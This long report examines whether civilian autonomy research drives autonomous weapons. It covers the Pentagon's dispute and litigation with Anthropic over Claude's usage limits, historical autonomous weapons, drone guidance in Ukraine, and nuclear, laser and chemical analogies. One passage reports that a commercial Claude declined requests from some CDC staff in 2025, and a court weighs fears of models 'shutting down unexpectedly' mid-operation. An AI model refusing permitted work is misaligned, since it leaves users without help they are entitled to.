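Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they "may prove critical for our national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Its refusal differs from Google's in 2018 because better models could remove Anthropic's reason for refusing.

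Hegseth argued that no supplier could have a veto over military operations, which the law already governs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its rules. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, made a related point about company rules in general, telling The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in war that belong to states. Yet the Pentagon's spokesman also said that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported.

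On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

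The government carried out the first threat. On the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even outside defence, and formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

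Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such sweeping penalties. Her ruling also blocked the wider bans on federal agencies and contractors.

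The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the other law, upholding the designation under it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had dismissed a slightly different risk. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off from a distance, but a model can decline a request by itself, as a commercial version of Claude did for some staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

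On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was apparently still undecided at the start of December 2026. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its purchases under one law, and Anthropic has kept both limits.

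### Did refusal stop the work?

OpenAI signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. By 1 May seven companies had signed such agreements, and their systems were to replace Claude (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* counts eight by including Oracle. The Pentagon lined up the replacements in nine weeks, but the six-month phase-out suggests that removing Claude from working systems was slower.

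Anthropic's refusal had some effect on what its replacements promised in public. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons or serve mass domestic surveillance, the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on. The Intercept reports that the contract nevertheless allows any use the government considers legal. Another of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. These promises are weaker than a contractual ban, but the companies might not have made them if Anthropic had quietly signed.

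There was probably no autonomous weapon project for Anthropic's refusal to stop. Horowitz says the Pentagon was not trying to get Anthropic to develop autonomous weapons run by language models, and that the dispute was over a possible future request. In April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no such weapon that used Claude or a comparable model. Autonomous weapons also usually have no data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud could not control them.

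| Company or group | What it ruled out | Does the rule still hold? | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Weapons | No, dropped in February 2025 | Palantir became the main supplier of Project Maven |
| OpenAI | All "military and warfare" uses | No, dropped in January 2024 | OpenAI now supplies the Pentagon itself |
| Auterion | Weapons | No | Auterion now supplies guidance kits |
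| Six robot makers, 2022 | Arming general-purpose robots | Apparently yes | Others armed similar robots |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Yes | Competitors took over its other military work; no known weapon of the disputed kind |

One company's refusal does little to stop a military buyer, who needs only one willing supplier. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight companies could do a job and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is about 17% (0.8⁸), so the buyer still finds a supplier about 83% of the time. But companies influence one another, and a shared rule or a joint protest by staff at several companies could make them all refuse, leaving the buyer without a supplier.

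Staff seem to have less influence now than in 2018, when employees made Google leave Maven. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI had already signed with the Pentagon, and Google signed within two months. The penalty for refusing may explain the difference. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Other companies that see this have a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms even if they don't care about the contract itself.

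### Universities and civil clauses

Many German universities have adopted a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. The tradition goes back to the Technical University of Berlin, which opened in 1946 as a deliberate break with its Nazi predecessor. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes similar commitments elsewhere. The Science Council of Japan vowed in 1950 never to do research for war, and the founding convention of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, excludes work for "military requirements".

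Governments have pushed against these rules since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civil and military aims, and the German research ministry proposed financial incentives for civilian and military institutions to work together. An expert commission advising the German government suggested ending the separation of civilian and military research altogether. That July, Bavaria passed a law forbidding its universities to adopt civil clauses. The management of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked in June 2024 whether its restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate, and opponents soon started a petition.

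In Japan the pressure began earlier, when the defence ministry started a research fund for universities in 2015. The Science Council responded in 2017 by reaffirming its vows not to do military research.

Altmann and colleagues want to keep the clauses, and they are more concerned with the freedom and openness of science than with weapon autonomy. Civil clauses are an incomplete barrier to autonomous weapons. A clause can stop a university from accepting a military contract, but it does not stop an army from reading the university's papers or downloading its software, as ETH Zurich found with PX4. It also does not bind graduates, so a company started by a former researcher can sell to militaries, as Auterion did.

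The clauses may do more to keep skilled people away from military projects. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), warn that military programmes are recruiting civilian AI researchers, often without telling them clearly or letting them opt out. They also report that armed forces around the world lack AI expertise. If so, a university that refuses joint projects is withholding scarce expertise. But its researchers can still take industry jobs, and military-funded work can move to other institutes or countries, so a clause at one university probably delays particular projects without affecting the whole field.

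### Civilian origins or defence money

The companies needed both a civilian industry and a defence customer to move into military work, but the customer seems to explain the timing. Skydio had a good tracker for years before it left the consumer market, and Auterion's software was free long before the Pentagon ordered 33,000 kits. Demand grew as the United States stopped buying Chinese drones for its forces, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Pentagon began spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology, according to Ayoub (2026) in *The Business of Military AI*.

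Companies without a civilian past have done at least as well from this money. Anduril has sold to the military since it started in 2017, and investors valued it at $30.5 billion in June 2025, twice as much as Applied Intuition. It is also closer to autonomous weapons than most companies with civilian origins, since its Altius drone may already be able to choose targets. Of those companies, Skydio sells reconnaissance, Kodiak sells self-driving, and Auterion sells guidance to a target that a person has picked. If civilian origins were what pushed companies towards weapon autonomy, one would expect these three to be closer to it than Anduril.

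Even Anduril benefited from consumer technology, since its founder, Palmer Luckey, made his fortune by selling the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian drone-guidance company The Fourth Law, previously ran Petcube, which makes cameras for watching pets remotely. He is unlikely to have gone into drone guidance without the invasion, but he already knew how to build a company around cheap cameras and software. Civilian industry gave Ukraine people who could start such companies within months, and a defence ministry could not have trained them in that time.

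Money explains less about the largest companies. The 2025 contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Google, or about 0.03% of its parent company's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Google probably valued good relations with the government more than the payment, and the treatment of Anthropic suggests how bad relations can harm a company. The state already wanted unrestricted use and pushed the industry to allow it, whereas in Volokh's version of the political-power mechanism, an industry grows strong enough to push the state towards B.

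## Military demand as the rival explanation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits a simple rival to the slippery-slope argument, which is that military demand drives weapon autonomy. Armed forces want machines that act alone because people react too slowly, radio links fail, and trained soldiers are scarce. They had such machines long before anyone sold a self-flying camera. On this view, they would have built today's autonomous weapons anyway, and civilian technology just happened to be available when they did.

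### Weapons that chose targets before civilian machines did

In 1943 both sides in the Battle of the Atlantic began using torpedoes that steered by sound. Aircraft dropped the American Mark 24 where a submarine had just dived, and it circled until its underwater microphones picked up a propeller. It sank its first U-boat that May. Germany's T5, in use from September, homed on the noise of ships escorting convoys. A person decided where and when to release these weapons, but they then steered toward the loudest suitable noise. U-boat crews therefore dived and went quiet after firing a T5 so that it would not turn back on them, and Allied ships towed noise-makers to draw it away.

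Automatic air defence dates from the same war. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the first such system, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and a radar laboratory at MIT. Bell Laboratories belonged to a telephone company, so civilian engineers helped even then, but they had no civilian autonomous machine to copy. Missiles later made automatic defence more urgent. Egyptian boats used them to sink the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, and in 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire without a sailor's command.

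Phalanx fires at any object that is coming closer, is on a predicted path to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within limits that the crew can adjust. If several objects meet these conditions, the gun generally engages the most imminent threat. It does not identify the objects, and guns of this type seldom carry equipment that recognises friendly aircraft. A sailor supervises and can stop it. Tank crews have even less time. A defence that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired from at least 400 metres away, so nobody would have time to approve each shot.

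The Harpy grew out of Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israel had great success against air defences with a mix of decoy drones and radar-homing missiles. Israel then built a single machine that could loiter like a drone and strike like a missile. The Harpy flies to an area its users have chosen, searches for a transmitting radar, and dives into it. It has no mode in which a person approves the attack.

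| Weapon | First used | What people decided | What the machine selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 and T5 torpedoes | 1943 | Where and when to release them | The loudest suitable propeller noise |
| Drozd, a Soviet defence for tanks | 1978 | When to switch it on | Incoming anti-tank missiles |
| Phalanx | 1980 | When to switch it on, and the speed limits | Fast objects on course to hit the ship |
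| Harpy | Early 1990s | The area and the kind of target | A radar that was transmitting |

By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen had identified 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 154 of which used autonomy in targeting. Of those, 49 could attack without a person's involvement, 50 advised an operator who made the decision, and 24 were surveillance systems. Public sources did not settle whether the other 31 could fire alone. Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming fire. At least 89 countries owned automatic air-defence systems. The count leaves out torpedoes and guided missiles, so it understates how common such weapons were. Machine learning for target recognition was still experimental in 2017, so the 49 can have owed little to the object detectors later found in Russian drones.

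This record shows that military demand can produce weapon autonomy by itself, but mostly against targets that are easy to tell apart. Few things other than missiles fly straight at a ship at such speed, and military radars emit distinctive signals. Engineers have worked since the 1970s on software that compares sensor data with stored patterns of tanks, aircraft or submarines. Forty years later, fielded versions still recognised only large, distinctive objects, and false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the slow progress to a shortage of training data, much of which was secret, and to machine learning being too unpredictable for armies to trust.

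The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile searches an area that its operator has set, looks for armoured vehicles, and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings by examining high-resolution radar images. The arms industry could therefore make a ground-attack weapon that discriminated to some degree between targets and other objects, at least for a customer willing to pay for a radar in every missile.

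Armed forces have not always wanted more autonomy. Germany, Britain and the United States started programmes for loitering weapons that could attack on their own, but cancelled them all. Cost and technical problems contributed, as did controversy over letting software choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Only Israel went ahead with such weapons, and in 2017 all four operational loitering weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were Israeli.

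### Jamming and the disappearing operator

In Ukraine, engineers removed the operator from drone flight in stages, and at each stage radio jamming gave them a reason to continue. At first a pilot flew the drone by radio all the way to its target. A jammer on or near the target can break that link in the last few hundred metres. From about mid-2023 both armies worked on machine vision that could guide the drone the rest of the way. Stepanenko (2025) writes in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that Ukraine wanted machine vision because drones were losing contact before they reached their targets.

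Terminal guidance works only if the pilot can bring the drone within sight of the target and mark it. In summer 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. If contact is lost before the pilot sees the target, the remaining options are a link that the enemy cannot jam or a drone that navigates and picks the target by itself. Jamming of satellite navigation adds to the pressure for autonomy, because a drone without a link or a satellite position has to find its way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

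By May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that did all this, apparently V2Us, in test groups of two to six. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered that autumn and the Molniyas that hit Zaporizhzhia in 2026 had no control link left to jam.

Drones can resist jamming without autonomy if their operators control them through fibre-optic cable, a form of wire guidance, which is decades old. Both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025, and Stepanenko reports that they turned to producing fibre-optic drones in quantity instead. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy only where it works better or costs less than the alternatives, and the cost of autonomy depends partly on civilian computers and software.

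Jamming is not fully independent of civilian work either. Russia also jammed satellite-guided weapons, and would have done so without hobby drones. But armies had far more reason to spread jammers among ordinary trenches and vehicles once cheap drones were attacking them. To that extent, hobby drones led to the jamming, which led to the autonomy, and military demand was a step on the slippery slope rather than a rival explanation.

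Ukraine also had a reason to want autonomy that did not depend on jamming. Russia has many more soldiers, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian officers and officials broadly share the aim of removing their own people from direct combat. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely, so the attack reduced the risk to soldiers but still required operators.

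### How much guidance helps

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged a target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also found that operators often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These drone counts are consistent with the success rates, which imply an average of five to ten drones per success without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it.

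A strike counts as successful here if it reaches a "reasonable radius" around the target, so some of these strikes may have done little damage. CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and the manufacturers had products to sell.

Stepanenko, in an account published about three months later, was much more sceptical and concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale in June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. Terminal guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but on quadcopters it had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS had reported lock-on at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

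Some of this gap probably comes from comparing different products, and some from counting only the drones that got close enough for the guidance to start. If jamming or a lost signal brings down half of all drones before that point, a 75% success rate in the last stretch means fewer than 40% of the drones launched succeed. The CSIS figures are best read as what good guidance could achieve in 2025, not as an army's average result.

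Purchases of AI-enhanced drones and guidance kits have grown since Ukraine began buying 10,000 such drones in 2024 and Auterion announced an order for 33,000 kits in 2025. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Germany had paid €90 million ($103 million) for 50,000 of the Ukrainian company SkyFall's FPV drones, equipped with Auterion's targeting software. That order equals about 0.6% of the 8 to 9 million FPV drones estimated for 2026. The share of guided drones is probably higher, since companies such as The Fourth Law also sell guidance modules separately, and there seems to be no complete public count.

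The German order works out at about $2,060 a drone. In the same month, Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reported that a $400 SkyFall drone had destroyed a Russian helicopter. If the CSIS success rates apply to both, a successful strike costs $2,000–4,000 with the SkyFall drone and about $2,600–2,900 with the guided one. The comparison is rough, because the two models may differ in more than software and the German price may cover other equipment. But it suggests that guidance at this price saves little on hardware. Buyers mainly get drones that less skilled pilots can use and that still hit when the signal fails.

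### Small steps or steps that work?

Under the small-change mechanism, armies and the public would accept each of these stages because it differed so little from the one before. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) describes the arms industry in roughly these terms. Slijper wrote the report for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Slijper surveyed 50 arms producers about their work on increasingly autonomous weapons and their policies on human control, and rated 30 "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice". The high-concern group included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon.

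A company went into that group if it worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer to the survey, so the figure of 30 partly reflects a lack of response. Slijper also chose companies for their size or relevance to the subject, so they do not represent the whole industry. The report shows that many firms were adding autonomy to their products. The Turkish company STM, for example, was improving its Kargu attack drone with AI that included facial recognition. But a list of products from a single year cannot show that customers accepted one step because they had accepted the step before.

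Slijper also writes that military AI is not necessarily a problem when it handles take-off, landing, navigation or refuelling. The small-change mechanism depends on even committed opponents accepting early steps like these.

If armies accept steps toward autonomy because the steps are small, they should keep small additions that bring little benefit and hesitate when a company offers the whole change at once. If they accept steps because they work, they should drop small additions that fail. Russia's experience with the Lancet fits the second pattern. Automatic lock-on was a modest addition to a drone that already had a pilot. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris, and Russia seems to have abandoned the feature for a time.

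The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that detects people up to three kilometres away, appears to fit the first pattern, although buyers' stated objection was about its reliability. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step, including firing, by itself. Prospective buyers said they worried that the gun might make mistakes, so DODAAM added modes with more human control. The company told the BBC that every current user had chosen the mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire.

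Israel's loitering weapons moved toward more human control. The Harpy has no human-controlled mode, but its successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, do. Autonomy was good enough for attacking radars, but users seem to prefer human control against valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. When Azerbaijan used the Harop against vehicles in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, including a bus full of volunteers, it reportedly kept a person in control.

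Performance explains these cases better than the small size of each change does, though small changes may still explain why outsiders so rarely object in time. An engineer can easily remove a drone's modem, and no parliament or review board has to approve a new weapon programme first, yet without the modem no person can approve the attack. Nearly all of Slijper's 50 companies were established arms producers extending weapons they already made. If small changes do lead gradually to weapon autonomy, most of them happen within the arms industry.

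### A command for autonomous warfare

The clearest recent sign of demand from a state is the US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The armed services usually buy the equipment that American combatant commands use. This command would also have powers like those of a service, and Hegseth wants it to combine buying with operations so that soldiers, engineers and companies can change equipment quickly.

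The Pentagon has backed the plan with a budget request, seeking to triple spending on autonomous warfare and proposing $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon also lists AI-powered swarms among the main projects of its AI strategy.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and formally creating it takes an act of Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and says a commander will be nominated by 7 January. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. This fallback plan suggests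 that the administration strongly wants the command.

But the command is weaker evidence for the rival explanation than it looks. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which covers drones with a pilot as well as those without. The memo's summary of that mission does not mention weapons that select their own targets. The American demand is real, but civilian industry helped create it, because the Pentagon is reacting to Ukraine, whose drones came largely from the hobby market. *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare* (Chastain, 2026) highlights a quotation that credits cheap computing and "advanced commercial manufacturing" with the spread of low-cost precision strike. In the decision rule, this is the case where civilian parts help a rival build a weapon, which raises the weapon's value to everyone else.

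### Without civilian chips and models

Companies would have made ordinary chips without any work on civilian autonomy, so a fair counterfactual keeps those chips. It removes only what civilian autonomy supplied, which was stable hobby drones, small computers designed for robots, and free software that recognises objects. The table gives rough judgments about that world. Its delays are guesses based on how slowly military target recognition advanced before 2017 and on prices given earlier.

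| System | Would it exist? | How much later? | At what price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedoes, Phalanx, Harpy | Yes | No later | The same |
| Terminal guidance on costly munitions such as the Lancet | Yes | Perhaps a year or two | Slightly higher |
| Terminal guidance on small, cheap drones | Probably | Several years, so perhaps too late for this war | Thousands of dollars a drone, compared with $50–100 for The Fourth Law's module |
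| Drones that pick out vehicles by camera, such as the V2U | Probably, but only from large states | Perhaps five to ten years | Closer to the Lancet's $50,000 than to the Molniya's $300–5,000 |
| The same ability on a Molniya | Doubtful | Perhaps not until the 2030s | Too high for a disposable drone |

Military demand can produce weapons faster than these guesses allow. American engineers began work on the Mark 24 torpedo around the end of 1941 and had it in combat about a year and a half later. A government that had put comparable effort into machine vision from 2022 might have fielded a crude system by 2024. But the torpedo's designers included scientists from Bell Laboratories and Harvard who already understood sound. The equivalent experts in 2022 were computer-vision researchers, whose field had developed through work on photographs and driverless cars, and there would have been far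 fewer of them in this imagined world.

However, civilian models do not meet all of an army's needs. Stepanenko cites an expert at CSIS who said in 2025 that the commercial and open-source AI behind Ukraine's drones was reaching its "glass ceilings" without more investment. The next improvements need battlefield images, which no civilian company has. In September 2026, Ukraine opened 5 million frames of combat footage to as many as 12 British defence firms (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). A developer starting today could do without the latest civilian research more easily than one starting in 2022.

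The civilian contribution that would be hardest to replace is low price. At the Lancet's price, the Molniyas that Russia launched in September 2025 would have cost about $110 million instead of at most $11 million. A large state could pay that for a month of attacks, but the volunteers who built the first Molniyas in a garage could not have afforded even a few test flights at that price.

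## Nuclear power, lasers and chemistry compared

Nuclear reactors, lasers, industrial chemicals and biotechnology have all spread widely in civilian life, yet each could supply a weapon that most states have either never built or agreed to give up. If autonomy is like these technologies, civilian progress may never lead to the general use of autonomous weapons. Whether the comparison is apt depends on why states held back in each case, since a shortage of uranium can limit bomb-making but software is not scarce.

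### Reactors and bombs

In 2017, 31 countries operated nuclear power stations, and 24 of them had no nuclear weapons. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its own. Israel and North Korea built theirs without a working nuclear power industry.

Since the 1940s, analysts have expected reactors to spread the bomb in three ways. A power programme trains scientists and can produce bomb material (Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism). It creates an agency that may want a bigger budget (his political-power mechanism). It also provides cover for a military programme by giving the government an innocent explanation for buying suspicious equipment. Volokh's list has no equivalent of this third route.

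*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that civilian nuclear assistance makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had this effect. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) presents a data set of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000.

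Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked instead at power stations. For every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The one-year gap reduces the risk of treating a reactor that resulted from a weapons programme as its cause.

| Country's situation in a given year | Number of country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
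|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

Reactor states were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme on the narrower measure. On the broader one they were more than twice as likely, though that difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The percentages are based on only about 15 programme starts, and the 0.51% represents four. One of the four was by Iran, which had already suspended work on its reactor when it began seeking weapons. Leaving Iran out weakens the result considerably.

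Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build whether or not they have a nuclear power industry. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, six of which controlled for such differences. Reactor states were less likely to seek weapons in seven of the nine, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of them. In the model that used the broad measure and controlled for wealth and industry, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, while a basic industrial capacity multiplied them by seven.

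A 40% increase would still count as a slippery slope under Volokh's definition. At 0.20% a year, a country has about a 6% chance of starting a weapons programme over 30 years, and a 40% increase would raise that to about 8%. Reactors would then raise the risk but still rarely lead to weapons. Miller acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases, so his data are evidence against a large effect but cannot rule out a modest one.

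The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power without starting to build a reactor. Miller left out research reactors, which many more countries have. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so only a measure like Fuhrmann's captures that route to the bomb. But a government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb has a reason to sign agreements, so the wish for weapons may explain part of Fuhrmann's result.

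Both findings can be right if skills and training spread the ability to make weapons while a large, visible power station adds little to the danger. Autonomy spreads mostly through skills, published papers and small components, so Fuhrmann's result is the closer comparison.

### Why power stations did not lead to bombs

Miller agrees that reactors make a bomb technically easier. He attributes the weak link to governments, which feared that reactors would lead to bombs and acted to prevent it. A country with a nuclear power programme buys from foreign firms, has facilities that spies and satellites can watch, and usually has to accept international inspection. It is also easier to punish. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to ask for inspections and a promise of peaceful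 use before they export. A state caught seeking a bomb could therefore lose its fuel supply and the electricity its reactors generate.

In the 1970s the United States used this kind of pressure to stop or restrict sales of sensitive equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. All five buyers had said the equipment was for nuclear energy.

A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better without a power station. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired equipment to enrich uranium. It was probably only a few years from making a crude weapon without a reactor when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. The CIA had judged in 1983 that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended heavily on a foreign supplier providing a reactor soon.

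Miller calls the old fear of nuclear power partly "a self-defeating prophecy". Governments spent decades building barriers between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, so nuclear power is poor evidence that civilian technology is harmless if governments leave it alone. They could build those barriers because bomb material is hard to make and the industry that handles it has few suppliers. Nobody has built comparable barriers around computer vision or small drones, which have far more suppliers.

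### Lasers

Lasers read barcodes in supermarkets, carry internet traffic through optical fibre and reshape people's eyes in surgery. Armies also use them to measure distances and guide bombs. By the early 1990s some armies were developing lasers to blind enemy soldiers. A Chinese company was offering one for sale by 1995, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted version until the Pentagon cancelled it that year.

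In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls this a ban on a weapon that no army had yet deployed and treats it as the model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a standard weapon.

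The protocol does not restrict civilian lasers or most military ones. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness in people using their unaided eyes, so whether a laser is banned depends on what its designer intended. It exempts accidental blinding by military lasers used for other purposes. The protocol has no inspectors, although nobody could tell from a laser factory's output alone how every customer will use its lasers.

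The ban on blinding lasers has probably held mainly because armies had little to lose. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) calls these weapons an "exotic niche capability" that states could give up with little military disadvantage. Armies have many other ways to disable soldiers. Revulsion at deliberate blinding surely helped too.

### Chemistry

The chemical industry did lead to weapons. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial product. Fritz Haber, the chemist whose work on ammonia had given German industry its high-pressure methods, organised the attack. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at I.G. Farben, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for new insecticides. Germany later made about 12,000 tonnes of it.

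Germany never used tabun on the battlefield. Even in the First World War, gas had killed fewer soldiers than shells. Troops with masks could survive a gas attack, and the gas then slowed the attacker's own advance. German leaders also feared that the Allies would retaliate with gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons, but it let states keep stockpiles, and several did for decades.

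The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went much further. Eight of its 193 member states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Inspectors make more than 200 visits a year to civilian chemical plants. Almost every country uses industrial chemicals, but only a handful of governments are suspected of keeping chemical weapons today.

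The treaty's drafting is useful for thinking about autonomy because it lets governments ban a weapon without restricting peaceful uses of the chemical in it. The treaty lists the most dangerous substances, but also treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. A water company can therefore buy chlorine freely, while an army that puts chlorine in a bomb breaks the law.

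Governments have still violated the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Britain says two Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. Islamic State, the group that bombed soldiers from camera drones, also made and used mustard gas. A treaty with inspectors has made chemical attacks rare and politically damaging to admit, but a determined government that has a use for chemical weapons can still carry them out.

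Inspection is only one reason for the treaty's success. States had fought major wars without gas before there were any inspections, and the countries that destroyed their stocks had other weapons they valued more. Chemical weapons were of limited use and provoked unusually strong disgust, and inspections then helped governments trust one another enough to disarm.

### Biotechnology and the hidden case

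Civilian biotechnology is also widespread, and at first it looks like an even better example of restraint. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons entirely and took effect in 1975. Anyone counting cases in 1980 would have listed the Soviet Union as a country that had an advanced biological industry and had renounced biological weapons.

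The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s by setting up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Thousands of its scientists worked secretly on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

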